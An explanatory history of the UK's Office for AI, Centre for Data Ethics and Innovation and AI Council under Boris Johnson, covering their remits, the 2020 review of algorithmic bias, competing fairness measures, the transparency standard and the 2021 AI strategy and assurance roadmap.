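# The UK's AI bodies under Boris Johnson, 2019–2022: the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Council

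## The three bodies and what each was set up to do

The Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) and the AI Council were three small bodies that worked on artificial intelligence for the UK government while Boris Johnson was prime minister, from July 2019 to September 2022. The Office for AI was a team of civil servants who wrote and ran policy. The CDEI was an expert committee on the trustworthy use of data and AI, with its own staff. The AI Council was a panel of outside advisers. Theresa May's government planned or created all three in 2017 and 2018, but they did most of their work under Johnson. Johnson had some interest in the subject himself, and much of his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2019 was about the promise and dangers of new technology.

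The Office for AI and the AI Council came out of industrial policy. In October 2017 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who was Facebook's vice president of AI by 2018, published an independent review of how to grow the British AI industry. Ministers responded in April 2018 with joint commitments by government, companies and universities. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* valued the package at up to £0.95 billion, made up of £603 million in newly allocated money and £342 million from existing budgets. Another £250 million was for connected and self-driving vehicles. The total includes contributions from industry and universities, so it overstates what the taxpayer spent. The package included £93 million for robots that work in places such as nuclear sites and deep mines, and up to £20 million for AI in services such as law and insurance.

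The AI and Data Grand Challenge was the looser programme behind the deal. May's industrial strategy of November 2017 named four "Grand Challenges", long-term themes on which Britain was to lead the world: AI and data, transport, clean growth and ageing. In practice, much of the AI and data challenge concerned health. Its stated mission was to use data and AI to transform the prevention, early diagnosis and treatment of chronic diseases by 2030, and ministers announced £210 million for research on early diagnosis and precision medicine. According to the UK government's progress report *AI Sector Deal* (2019), £50 million had gone into five centres for AI in pathology and medical imaging by May 2019, with up to £50 million more to follow.

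### The Office for AI

The Office for AI was the only one of the three whose job was to write government policy and carry it out. It belonged jointly to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and to the business department, then called BEIS (Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy). Research Professional News reported the appointment of its head, Sana Khareghani, a civil servant and computer scientist. She was a deputy director, a fairly junior grade for someone coordinating a billion-pound programme across Whitehall. The office was also small. *Algorithm*, a magazine it produced in 2021, lists 18 staff.

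The Office for AI's first task was to agree a plan and measures of success for each part of the Sector Deal. It then had to report progress to the AI Council and answer to ministers in "challenge sessions". This was a little circular, because the Office was also the AI Council's secretariat, and the civil servants who reported on progress also arranged the Council's meetings and coordinated its papers. After September 2021 the Office's main responsibility was the National AI Strategy, the government's ten-year plan.

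The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists 16 doctoral training centres, backed by up to £100 million and meant to produce 1,000 PhDs over five years; £46 million for research fellowships; and up to 2,500 places on AI conversion courses for graduates of other subjects. It also lists three trials of "data trusts", legal structures in which an independent steward looks after data that several organisations share. Most of these entries record money announced or schemes launched. They are good evidence that the Office and its partners were busy, but it is hard to judge from them how much difference that work made.

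The Office's most practical product was a guide to buying AI for the public sector, which it wrote with the World Economic Forum and the government's own digital and purchasing teams. A draft was out by October 2019, when *Government issues guidelines on best AI procurement* (Flood, 2019) described it as an aid to evaluating suppliers. The final version followed on 8 June 2020.

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) sets out ten considerations that amount to a sequence of steps. Before approaching any supplier, a department checks what data it has, looks for flaws and bias, and either fixes them or plans around them. It also begins an "AI impact assessment" of the public benefit, the effects on people, the possible bias and the whole-life cost, with points at which the project can be stopped. The invitation to tender then describes the problem and leaves suppliers to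 propose the solution. Suppliers should explain where their training data came from, how their model selects its variables and what they will do about bias. The Office for AI warned against "black box" systems, whose reasoning the buyer cannot follow, on commercial as well as ethical grounds, because a department that does not understand its software will struggle to move to another supplier. Testing continues after the contract starts, since some faults appear only in use.

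This advice was specific and sensible, but it had no legal force of its own. The Office aimed it at central government departments and said that other public bodies "may also follow" it. The Office advised departments only to "consider" an independent audit of an algorithm. The legal requirements mentioned in the guidelines came from procurement law, data protection law and the Public Sector Equality Duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their actions affect equality.

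The Office's other important text came at the end of Johnson's premiership. The Office had promised in *Algorithm* to publish a white paper on regulating AI within six months. On 18 July 2022, ten months after the strategy, the government instead published a preliminary outline, DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), and asked for replies to be sent to the Office for AI. DCMS records show that Khareghani had left the civil service on 29 April for a company called EscherCloud, and that the department had kept her away from decisions on the white paper during her notice period.

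Britain had no law written specifically for AI, only older rules that happened to apply to it. In the paper, DCMS found four faults with this arrangement: businesses could not tell which rules applied, regulators' remits overlapped, their powers differed, and some risks were not covered.

DCMS proposed to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology itself undefined. The European Commission had proposed a fairly fixed legal definition in April 2021, which DCMS thought too blunt. DCMS instead offered two characteristics by which regulators could recognise the systems that mattered, adaptiveness and autonomy. An adaptive system learns from data, so its logic can be hard to explain, and an autonomous one acts without continuous human control, so responsibility can be hard to assign. Six principles would apply across the economy: AI should be safe; it should be secure and work as designed; it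 should be suitably transparent and explainable; its developers and users should take account of fairness; an identifiable person or company should answer for it; and people should have a way to contest its results. Existing regulators would work out what each principle meant in their own fields, and would try guidance or voluntary measures first.

There is a reasonable case for this design, because the same technique can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and a medicines regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a new central AI authority would. DCMS admitted that the approach would be less uniform. The harder problem is that the plan depended on regulators choosing to act. The principles would have no statutory basis at first, and DCMS described them as "clear steers for regulators" that "will not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations". Some regulators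 lacked the legal flexibility to apply them, and others lacked the skills. Each regulator would define fairness for itself and could decide that it was not relevant in some contexts. DCMS had listed unequal powers among the faults of the existing system, yet it concluded that regulators did not need equal ones. It left open the option of legislating later and took comments until 26 September 2022, by which time Johnson had left office.

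### The CDEI

Ministers announced the CDEI in the Autumn Budget of 2017 and consulted on it the following summer. More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the official response to the consultation, set the CDEI's terms of reference. The CDEI would look ahead for risks and opportunities, including by searching existing regulation for gaps. It would also identify good practice, for example in codes of conduct, and advise ministers on changes to law, regulation or guidance.

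Respondents generally did not want another regulator, and the terms of reference gave the CDEI no power to inspect, order or fine. Some suggested a power to request information, but it did not get that either. They disagreed more sharply about the balance between ethics and innovation. Several businesses thought the plan had too much ethics and too little innovation, while charities and academics doubted that a body with close ties to industry could challenge unethical practice. The government replied that the two aims supported each other. It also told the CDEI to consider Britain's attractiveness to investors when giving advice, an instruction closer to the businesses' view.

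The CDEI was an expert committee that DCMS funded and staffed with civil servants. The CDEI (2019) stated in its first strategy that it was "not a separate legal entity". Ministers had promised to put it on a statutory footing later, with its existence and duties set by Act of Parliament. Its first chair, from July 2018 to July 2021, was Roger Taylor, whom SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* identifies as the founder of the healthcare data business Dr Foster. In September 2020 its board of outsiders included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the fertility specialist Robert Winston and a bishop, Steven Croft. The board oversaw the CDEI's work and was accountable for it, though Taylor had to agree each year's programme with the DCMS secretary of state. From 2021 the outsiders formed an "advisory board", again chosen by the secretary of state.

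The CDEI grew quickly. Its review of its first two years, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), reports that its staff rose from 3 in 2018 to 46 in 2021, and its annual budget from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22. That made it more than twice the size of the Office for AI, judging by the names in *Algorithm*. By the end of the 2022–23 financial year it had fallen to 29.9 full-time-equivalent staff, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

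According to the CDEI's strategy, the Office for AI and the AI Council promoted the AI sector as a whole, while the CDEI would get involved where a project raised questions of ethics or governance. For example, the Office ran the data trust trials with partners, and the CDEI advised on the ethics. The government committed to responding to the CDEI's substantive recommendations within six months, but not to accepting them.

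### The AI Council

In 2018 the AI Council had the most ambitious remit of the three bodies and the fewest resources. Under the Sector Deal it was to "drive action, oversee implementation of the deal, galvanise industry, and advise government". Ministers named Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the AI company CognitionX, as its chair that year, according to the UK government's *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*. (Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised the Office for AI separately.) The Council was due to meet for the first time by the middle of 2018, but in May 2019 the government was still anticipating that meeting.

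The UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* leaves out the council's earlier role of overseeing the deal. It describes a "non-statutory expert committee" that advises government and provides leadership to people working in AI. Members served in a "personal and voluntary capacity", which suggests that they were unpaid, and the document mentions no fee. They gave about two days a quarter. The chair and the two secretaries of state invited members to serve terms of up to three years, and members would not normally serve more than two terms.

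The membership list in the UK government's *AI Council* has 19 names. Industry supplied Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, Ann Cairns of Mastercard and Marc Warner of the AI consultancy Faculty, among others. Wendy Hall and Neil Lawrence, of Cambridge, were among the academics, and Rachel Dunscombe came from the NHS Digital Academy. One member, Patricia Hodgson, had sat on the CDEI's board. The Council had four aims:

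- to keep industry, academia and government talking to one another;
- to advise the Office for AI and the rest of government on priorities, opportunities and problems in AI policy;
- to share research expertise and look out for new technologies;
- to work on public perceptions of AI and raise the profile of the Grand Challenge.

Departments were supposed to respond to the AI Council's recommendations at its next quarterly meeting, sooner than the CDEI could expect a response. As with the CDEI, they had committed to replying but not to adopting the recommendations.

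### Who could act against a biased algorithm

An example shows how the work was divided among the three bodies. Suppose a local authority buys software that scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud, and a clerk uses the score to decide whom to investigate. This is algorithmic decision-making, in which an algorithm makes, or helps a person make, a decision about an individual. If the software also flags disabled claimants more often than others with similar records, that is algorithmic bias, a systematic skew that leads to unfair outcomes.

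The CDEI could study the problem, publish good practice for local authorities and recommend a change in the law to ministers. It could not make this authority hand over its data or switch the software off. The AI Council might raise the general issue with ministers at a quarterly meeting, but it would have no role in the individual case. The Office for AI would draft the policy response, perhaps as new guidance or as a fairness principle of the kind DCMS proposed in 2022. The Office's procurement guidelines already included advice that buyers check their data for bias, but they were written for central government, and a local authority would not have broken any rule merely by failing to read them.

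Regulators with powers granted by Parliament handled enforcement, and two of them matter here. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) polices data protection law, which includes rules on automated decisions, and can fine organisations that break it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with equality law, which applies whenever the use of AI produces discriminatory outcomes. The Commission cannot issue fines, as DCMS acknowledged in a footnote to the 2022 paper, but it can go to court through judicial review. The claimants' main complaint would be discrimination, but the ICO could fine the authority only if it had also broken data protection law.

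## The 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decision-making

In the October 2018 Budget, the chancellor announced that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) would investigate bias in algorithmic decision-making. The pandemic delayed the work, and the CDEI published its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, with 17 recommendations, on 27 November 2020. That August, a national row over an algorithm that helped set school exam grades had brought the subject to attention beyond specialists. Roger Taylor, who chaired both the CDEI and the exams regulator Ofqual, took no part in the final changes to the review.

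The CDEI considered only decisions that seriously affect an individual, such as whether someone gets a loan or a job interview. It studied recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, which all make many such decisions and have a history of bias in them. It did not claim that these were the worst cases. The review largely excluded facial recognition and online advertising.

The CDEI relied heavily on what organisations chose to tell it. It put out an open call for evidence, interviewed finance and recruitment companies, and met police forces and councils. It also commissioned the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a security think tank, to study policing, and Faculty, the consultancy of AI Council member Marc Warner, to compare technical methods for reducing bias.

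The polling company Deltapoll surveyed the public before and after the exams row. Beforehand, 57% of people knew that organisations used algorithms to support decisions about them, and 19% of that group objected in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm doing so. By October, 62% knew and 23% of them objected. The CDEI concluded that attitudes had not changed dramatically. But the question left out much of the problem by specifying a fair and accurate algorithm, since people who were angry about their grades in August did not think the algorithm was fair or accurate.

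### Four sectors

Recruiters were quickly adopting algorithmic tools at every stage from advertising jobs to selecting candidates. Human recruiters showed considerable bias, which the tools might reduce. The CDEI cited research which found that applicants from ethnic minorities in Britain had to send up to 60% more applications than white applicants to get a positive reply. But software that learns from a company's past hiring can learn its prejudices. One company's model treated the name Jared as a key sign of a successful applicant, and an Amazon system never got beyond development because tests showed that it consistently marked down women's CVs. Recruiters were better than the other sectors at collecting data on applicants' sex and ethnicity, so they could look for bias. They had no British standard to test against, however, and many software suppliers used an American threshold, the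 "four-fifths rule", which has no standing in UK law.

Banks had more experience of algorithms and a clearer regulatory position, under the Financial Conduct Authority, but many could not check their own results. They generally avoided collecting data on protected characteristics, such as race, sex and disability, on which the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination. For credit scoring, most still used logistic regression, an older statistical method that is fairly easy to explain to customers. In an online experiment for the CDEI, the Behavioural Insights Team found that people moved twice as much money away from banks with loan algorithms when they learned that the algorithms used social media data or proxies for protected characteristics.

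Police forces had few tools in operation, although 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using or developing software to predict where crime would happen. Durham's force was using a tool that sorted people by their risk of offending within two years. RUSI found widespread concern among the police about the lack of national guidance, and one senior officer called the situation "a patchwork quilt". The CDEI knew of no evidence that any British police algorithm was racially biased, but there was little evidence of any kind about how well these tools worked. There was reason to worry about the data, because an algorithm that learns from police records may learn where officers have looked for crime, and Home Office figures showed that Black people were 9.7 times more likely than white people to be stopped and searched.

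Councils had lost £16 billion of funding over a decade and hoped prediction would help them target their services. The *Guardian* had found that at least 140 of 408 councils had paid for software for tasks such as detecting benefit fraud or identifying children at risk, but nobody had a full count. Researchers at Cardiff University sent freedom of information requests to find out more, but a fifth were delayed or went unanswered. The CDEI thought many councils would gain more from fixing their data than from buying advanced tools. Some had held off buying them because they could not afford to follow up the cases the software would flag.

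### The whole decision, and the data to check it

The CDEI argued for judging the whole decision process, of which the algorithm is usually only a part. A test of the software alone would miss a police officer who follows a risk score without thinking, or who ignores it when it conflicts with a prejudice. What the algorithm replaces also matters, because a flawed tool may still be fairer than the people who did the job before.

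The CDEI's best example was from 1988, when the Commission for Racial Equality found a London medical school guilty of discrimination. The school had chosen applicants for interview using a computer program that was biased against women and people with non-European names. The developers had built the program to copy the decisions of the school's admissions staff, which it did with 90–95% accuracy. The school nonetheless admitted a higher proportion of non-European students than most other London medical schools. The staff's bias would probably never have been discovered if they had kept making the decisions by hand.

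To find bias like this, an organisation needs data on characteristics such as the sex and race of the people it makes decisions about. Many organisations try to be fair by leaving this data out. This prevents the most direct kind of discrimination, but a postcode can stand in for race, and without the data nobody can tell whether it has. Leaving the data out may also change little. After the European Court of Justice stopped insurers charging men and women different rates, British car insurers turned to factors such as occupation and engine size, and men still paid significantly more. No court had decided whether that was legitimate pricing of risk or indirect discrimination.

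The CDEI therefore wanted organisations to collect more data on protected characteristics. Several of those it spoke to wrongly believed that data protection law forbade this. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows the use of sensitive data to monitor equality between groups, though not to make decisions about particular individuals. Organisations did face other obstacles, because customers might not trust an insurer that asked about their ethnicity, and companies feared finding evidence of their own past discrimination. The CDEI suggested that a trusted third party, perhaps the Office for National Statistics, could hold the data and test companies' algorithms for them, but few working examples existed.

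### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Even with perfect data, an organisation has to decide what it means by fair. The CDEI gave the example of a bank that could offer men and women the same chance of a loan, or the same chance to men and women with the same income. Either sounds reasonable, but a bank that takes income into account cannot do both, because men earn more on average.

Faculty picked out four measures of fairness between groups as the most practical for developers:

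- Demographic parity: each group has the same approval rate.
- Conditional demographic parity: approval rates are the same once a legitimate factor, such as income, has been taken into account.
- Equalised odds: people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and so do people who would default.
- Calibration: a given score is equally reliable for each group, so that a score of 70% means a 70% chance of repayment in both.

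A hypothetical example illustrates the conflict. A bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. The table shows three ways of choosing applicants, with the first group's figure before the second's.

| Lending rule | Approved | Good borrowers refused | Approved borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 60 and 30 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
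| Equal approval | 45 and 45 | 15 and 0 | 0 and 15 |
| Imperfect but calibrated score | 80 and 20 | 4 and 16 | 24 and 6 |

A predictor that makes no mistakes satisfies both equalised odds and calibration. It fails demographic parity because it approves the first group at twice the rate of the second. To approve 45 people from each group, the bank must turn away 15 good borrowers in the first. The second has only 30 good borrowers, so the bank must also lend to 15 people there who will default. It makes 90 loans in either case.

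Real predictors are imperfect, which creates another conflict. In the last row of the table, the bank's software sorts applicants into a high band, where 70% repay, and a low band, where 20% repay. These rates are the same for both groups, so the score is calibrated. The bank lends to everyone in the high band and no one else, so it refuses 4 of the 60 good borrowers in the first group (7%) but 16 of the 30 in the second (53%). A good borrower from the second group would have a strong complaint, even though the score is calibrated.

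A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its scores were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were roughly twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high risk score. No adjustment can fully satisfy both standards when prediction is imperfect and the underlying rates differ between groups.

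If one group repays loans less often because past discrimination has left it poorer, even a lender that predicts repayment perfectly will carry that disadvantage forward. The CDEI did not choose between definitions of fairness. It thought that the choice depended on context and needed public consent, and that organisations should not leave it to data scientists. This is reasonable, but it gave a bank or a council little help in choosing one.

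The law limits the choice as well. Suppose the two groups in the illustration are men and women. To reach 45 approvals each, the bank has to refuse 15 men whom it would have accepted had they been women. That is direct discrimination, which the Equality Act generally forbids even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. Indirect discrimination, where a general rule puts one group at a disadvantage, can be lawful if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The CDEI therefore thought that a company could probably rebalance its model's training data, but would take a legal risk if it set different approval thresholds for different groups. It could not say exactly which techniques were lawful, but it warned organisations against exaggerating the risk, since the law would generally support careful attempts to reduce bias.

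### The recommendations

The CDEI addressed ten of its recommendations to government and seven to regulators, including one addressed jointly to regulators and industry bodies. The numbers in brackets are the CDEI's own.

- Central government should support diversity in the technology workforce (5) and data partnerships aimed at reducing bias (8). It should write guidance for councils that buy or build algorithmic tools (4), on the use of protected-characteristic data (6) and on what the Equality Act requires, including which ways of correcting bias are lawful (10). If the guidance did not settle matters, it should consider new regulations or amend the Act (11). It should also make public bodies disclose their use of algorithms (16).
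- The Home Office should settle which national policing bodies are responsible for data analytics (3).
- The Office for National Statistics, with government, should open its secure research data to more organisations that want to study bias (7).
- The Cabinet Office and the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body, should put minimum ethical standards for AI into model contracts (17).
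- The Equality and Human Rights Commission should update its recruitment guidance (1) and make sure that it can investigate algorithmic discrimination (12).
- The Information Commissioner's Office should find out why recruiters were not consistently following its guidance on automated decisions (2).
- Regulators in general should produce technical guidance for their sectors (9), include algorithmic discrimination in their enforcement work (13), develop tools such as audit standards and certification (14) and coordinate with one another (15).

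Recommendation 16, the most demanding, called for a transparency duty on every public sector organisation whose algorithms had "a significant influence on significant decisions affecting individuals". Government would first run a project to define the duty more exactly and pilot a way of carrying it out. Whatever the details, organisations would have to publish, without waiting for a request, how they decided to use an algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the overall decision, and what they had done to treat people fairly.

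The duty would cover a tool that sorted people into high, medium and low risk, but not a website chatbot that suggested pages, because little depended on its suggestions. The CDEI accepted that national security would require some exemptions, but thought that publishing less detail would usually be enough to protect suppliers' trade secrets and stop people gaming a system. It noted that citizens could arguably obtain most of this information already under freedom of information and data protection law, but only if they knew what to ask for.

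### Bridges and the argument over a new law

The CDEI had almost no case law to go on. The main exception was *Bridges v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided on 11 August 2020, after most of the work on the review was complete. South Wales Police had been trialling live facial recognition in public places since 2017. The court found the trials unlawful, partly because the force had breached the Public Sector Equality Duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

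The force lost on this point because it had not checked whether the software was biased, although there was no evidence that it was. The CDEI took the judgment to mean that public bodies probably had to look for bias before they introduced an algorithm and keep looking afterwards. This made it easier to argue that existing law already had some effect, at least in the public sector. The duty does not normally apply to private banks or employers.

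*Bridges* fitted the CDEI's view that Britain did not yet need a new regulator or new primary legislation. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, had called for a regulator of algorithms. The CDEI replied that algorithms were usually one part of a decision that a sector regulator already oversaw, and that a separate regime could hold human and automated decisions to different standards. It wanted government to clarify the existing law first and expected that Parliament would eventually have to revisit the legislation. Like DCMS's 2022 plan, the CDEI's approach depended on the regulators. The CDEI reported that many of them lacked the money or expertise to deal with algorithmic bias, or did not treat it as a priority, and that the Equality and Human Rights Commission had no programme dedicated to it.

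One of the review's three independent advisers, the head of the Institute for the Future of Work, objected on the day of publication. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020), the adviser supported the findings but wrote that the remit, which hinged on the word "bias", had produced a review that "does not go far enough". A longer version, the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities is essential* (2020), explained that people associate "bias" with individual prejudice, while the deeper problem is that algorithms learn from an unequal society and make its inequalities worse. The adviser argued that voluntary guidance had not worked and that more of it would not help. The adviser's institute wanted an Accountability for Algorithms Act that would require organisations to assess how their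 systems affect equality and make reasonable adjustments. The adviser also regretted that the CDEI had not extended its transparency duty to private companies.

The complaint about the word "bias" is only partly fair. The CDEI discussed historical inequality at length and defined bias broadly enough to include it, but the review's remit excluded other kinds of unfairness, such as arbitrary decisions, which caused much of the anger over exam grades. The complaint about guidance is stronger, because the CDEI's main remedy was more guidance even though it had found recruiters neglecting the Information Commissioner's existing guidance on automated rejections.

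### What the government did

Ministers replied on 5 July 2021, just over seven months after publication, although the government had promised to answer the CDEI's recommendations within six. The UK government's *Appendix A* (2021) reported some progress. The Equality and Human Rights Commission was writing guidance on AI and the Public Sector Equality Duty, which it hoped to publish that September. A forum of 32 regulators and other organisations would set up a group to work on the recommendations. The CDEI was drafting guidance for councils on data analytics in children's social care, one of the many services that recommendation 4 covered. The Crown Commercial Service had written ethical requirements into a new purchasing system for AI, but the CDEI had also wanted them in general contracts, because public bodies often buy AI as part of something else.

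Ministers did not mention opening up the statistics office's data or clarifying which methods of correcting bias were lawful. The Commission's new guidance was for public authorities and companies carrying out public functions, so it would not help the bank in the illustration.

In response to recommendation 16, the UK government offered to develop and pilot "algorithmic transparency measures" later in the year. The CDEI had also asked for a pilot, but as preparation for a legal or administrative obligation, which ministers did not commit to.

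The first version of the algorithmic transparency standard, a template for public bodies to describe their tools, followed in November 2021. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, trials with public bodies in the first half of 2022 led to six published reports from central administrations, police forces and regulators. The standard was still voluntary when Johnson left office. An updated version appeared in January 2023.

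The algorithmic transparency standard became mandatory for government departments on 6 February 2024, more than three years after the review. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published that December, set out the details. The requirement would apply first to sixteen ministerial departments and the tax authority, then to the remaining departments and to agencies and other public bodies that serve or regularly deal with the public. They must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly, starting at the pilot stage. They can leave out information that they could withhold under freedom of information law.

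The requirement covers more kinds of tool than the CDEI had proposed, since it includes public chatbots, but far fewer organisations. It does not apply to police forces or councils, the two parts of the public sector that the CDEI had studied. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends the standard to the wider public sector. A council that uses software to score benefit claims for fraud therefore does not have to publish a record.

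By April 2026 there were 125 published records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. The pilots had produced six reports. Departments had also met a target to publish, by the end of 2025, records for all the eligible tools they had identified as of March that year. But the target excluded the departments' associated public bodies and relied on departments to identify their own tools, so the total does not show how many algorithms remain unrecorded.

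## The two roadmaps of 2021: a national AI strategy and a market for AI assurance

On 6 January 2021, less than six weeks after the CDEI published its review of bias, the AI Council published its *AI Roadmap*, a much broader programme of 16 recommendations. These drew on the views of the Council's members and more than 100 other experts. The Council's main request was for a National AI Strategy, with rising investment for at least ten years. The government published a strategy that September, in which it promised a second roadmap, from the CDEI, on how to build an industry that checks AI systems.

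### What the AI Council asked for

The Council had two messages. Britain should "double down" on its recent investment in AI, and it should plan for the next 10 to 50 years, because the technology was changing quickly. The Council pointed out that Germany had committed €3.1 billion to AI up to 2025 and France €1.5 billion up to 2022. It did not say how much Britain should spend, and none of its recommendations names a sum. The recommendations fell under four "pillars":

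- **Research (1–3):** more public money and easier access to foreign talent; a national role and secure funding for the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI and data science; and "moonshots", high-risk research programmes on problems such as making AI explainable.
- **Skills and diversity (4–6):** a ten-year programme of advanced training, close tracking of who works in AI, and AI and data literacy for everyone.
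- **Data, infrastructure and public trust (7–10):** better access to data, standards for governing it, public scrutiny of automated decisions, and a leading role for Britain abroad.
- **Adoption (11–16):** help for companies that buy AI and for start-ups that sell it, better public procurement, and the use of AI in health, defence and cutting carbon emissions.

The Turing Institute had 369 fellows by 2020, but the UK AI Council thought the institute's membership model was unintentionally excluding excellent research teams in other parts of the country. The council suggested making the institute the headquarters of a network of regional centres that would do research and retrain local workers. The institute would need long-term public funding to plan for this.

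Since the Hall–Pesenti review of 2017, the government had paid for new apprenticeships, master's courses and PhDs. The Council's boldest estimate was that demand would justify five to ten times as many places as the review had proposed. The Council did not explain how it arrived at this range.

On literacy, the Council wanted every child to leave school knowing what questions to ask about an AI product and what risks to look for. AI would become a school subject of its own, which might take a decade. In the meantime it proposed a training programme for all teachers, with a deadline for finishing it, and an online academy for teachers and adult learners.

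The roadmap's most radical idea was a Public Interest Data Bill, which the UK AI Council suggested in the chapter on public trust but did not include in its 16 recommendations. The Council said the bill could combine transparency about automated decisions, a right for the public to give meaningful input, and the ability to enforce sanctions. It reasoned that technology companies profit from data about people collectively, while the law mostly protects people individually, for example by requiring their consent.

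This matters in cases like the local authority software that flags disabled claimants for fraud more often than others. Each claimant sees only their own case, so none can see the pattern, and asking each for consent would not reveal it. Under the kind of bill the Council had in mind, the authority would probably have to disclose the software's purpose, training data and effects, and involve the public in assessing them. This went well beyond the transparency duty the CDEI had just proposed, which covered only the first of the three parts. But the Council gave the bill only a few sentences, and did not say what the penalties would be or whether an authority would have to act on what the public told it.

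### What the government took up

The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* (2021) on 22 September. It credited the Council with the "central call" for such a document and set out three aims for the next ten years: to invest in AI, to spread its use across all sectors and regions, and to govern it well. It reported that government had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014, but the strategy's lists of future actions contained no sums. Of the twelve actions on investment, six were reports, reviews, consultations or promises to consider something. In a statement to Parliament, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), DCMS said that the Office for AI would publish a plan for carrying out the strategy and monitoring its results.

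The Turing Institute was to be the "hub" of a new national research programme linking centres around the country, as the Council had wanted. However, the actions did not include the long-term funding that the Council had also wanted for the Institute.

The UK government diluted the proposals on skills much more, although its own evidence supported the Council. Employers had found 69% of vacancies in AI and data science hard to fill, and half of the firms in one survey said that a lack of suitable candidates had affected their business plans. More than 1,200 students had enrolled in the first year of the conversion courses for graduates of other subjects, and over 40% of them were women and a quarter were black. This early success was a good argument for expanding the courses, but ministers promised only to continue "existing interventions". They did more to bring in people from abroad, with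 measures that included a visa for graduates of top foreign universities who did not yet have a job offer.

For schools, the government offered better careers information and support for the National Centre for Computing Education so that the centre's AI programmes would reach more children. It did not take up the online academy or set a deadline for training teachers.

Ministers had already hinted at how they would treat public scrutiny. In its July 2021 update on algorithmic bias, the government said that recommendations 8, on data governance, and 10, on Britain's international role, would go into the strategy. It did not mention recommendation 9, on public scrutiny of automated decisions, although it was the closest to the update's subject.

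The strategy did not include a Public Interest Data Bill. The government was working on the algorithmic transparency standard, and a consultation on data protection that month asked about requiring public bodies to be transparent when they use algorithms to make decisions. It also put people's existing rights over automated decisions under review. Ministers therefore kept some form of transparency but did not propose a right to public input or new sanctions. The Council had also suggested asking an independent body to recommend the next steps in governing AI. Ministers gave that job to the Office for AI, which was to write a white paper.

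The government was more receptive to the Council's proposals on adoption. Ministers promised strategies for AI in defence and in health and social care, and a programme for industries that could use AI but had been slow to do so. The Council had warned that growing AI companies struggled to raise later rounds of investment while staying in British ownership, and the government agreed to study the problem and report in autumn 2022.

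In one area ministers went further than the 16 recommendations. They wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would pose if its aims were not aligned with human ones. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety, and officials would work with researchers and the security services on preventing catastrophic risks. Ministers acknowledged that many people still regarded the subject as science fiction. The commitment was early, but it too was a promise to study the problem.

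### How AI assurance is meant to work

The CDEI published the second roadmap, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), on 8 December, within the three months ministers had promised. It came in a short version for decision-makers and an extended one. AI assurance means checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the evidence to those who rely on it. The CDEI said assurance has to solve two problems: finding reliable evidence (the information problem) and passing it on in a form people can use (the communication problem). If either goes unsolved, people may trust a bad system or refuse to use a good one.

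The CDEI divided those involved into four groups:

- the supply chain: developers, the executives who buy their systems, the staff who use them and the people affected by the results;
- assurance providers, such as auditors and certification companies;
- independent researchers, journalists and activists;
- supporting bodies: government, regulators, and the organisations that write standards, run professions and accredit certifiers.

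It also named six priority areas and found weaknesses in all of them. Demand for assurance was limited, and the market of providers was fragmented. Many competing efforts to write standards were under way, but few produced standards that an auditor could use. Nobody knew what an AI assurance profession should look like. Some regulators had turned their concerns into requirements that an outsider could check, but most had not. Links between companies and independent researchers were poor, even though researchers had made some of the most important discoveries. Joy Buolamwini's work at MIT, for example, had been critical in uncovering racial and gender bias in AI services from Microsoft, IBM and Amazon.

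Suppose a software company develops an AI program that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The developer tests how accurate it is and whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. But the developer wants to sell the program, so a careful employer will want somebody else to repeat the tests.

The auditor needs access to the program and its data, which the developer may refuse to protect its trade secrets. The auditor also has to choose a measure of fairness, and as with the bank loans, a program can pass on one measure and fail on another. The CDEI wanted standards bodies to agree on a few ways to measure bias. It did not expect them to agree on a single acceptable level of bias, since that depends on how people use the system.

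As the CDEI pointed out, a good test result shows that a system meets the goals set for it, but not that those goals are sensible. If the goal is to choose people like those the employer hired before, the program can do very well by repeating old prejudices, as the London medical school's program did. The auditor should therefore also look at how the developer chose the goal and how the employer will monitor the program once it is in use.

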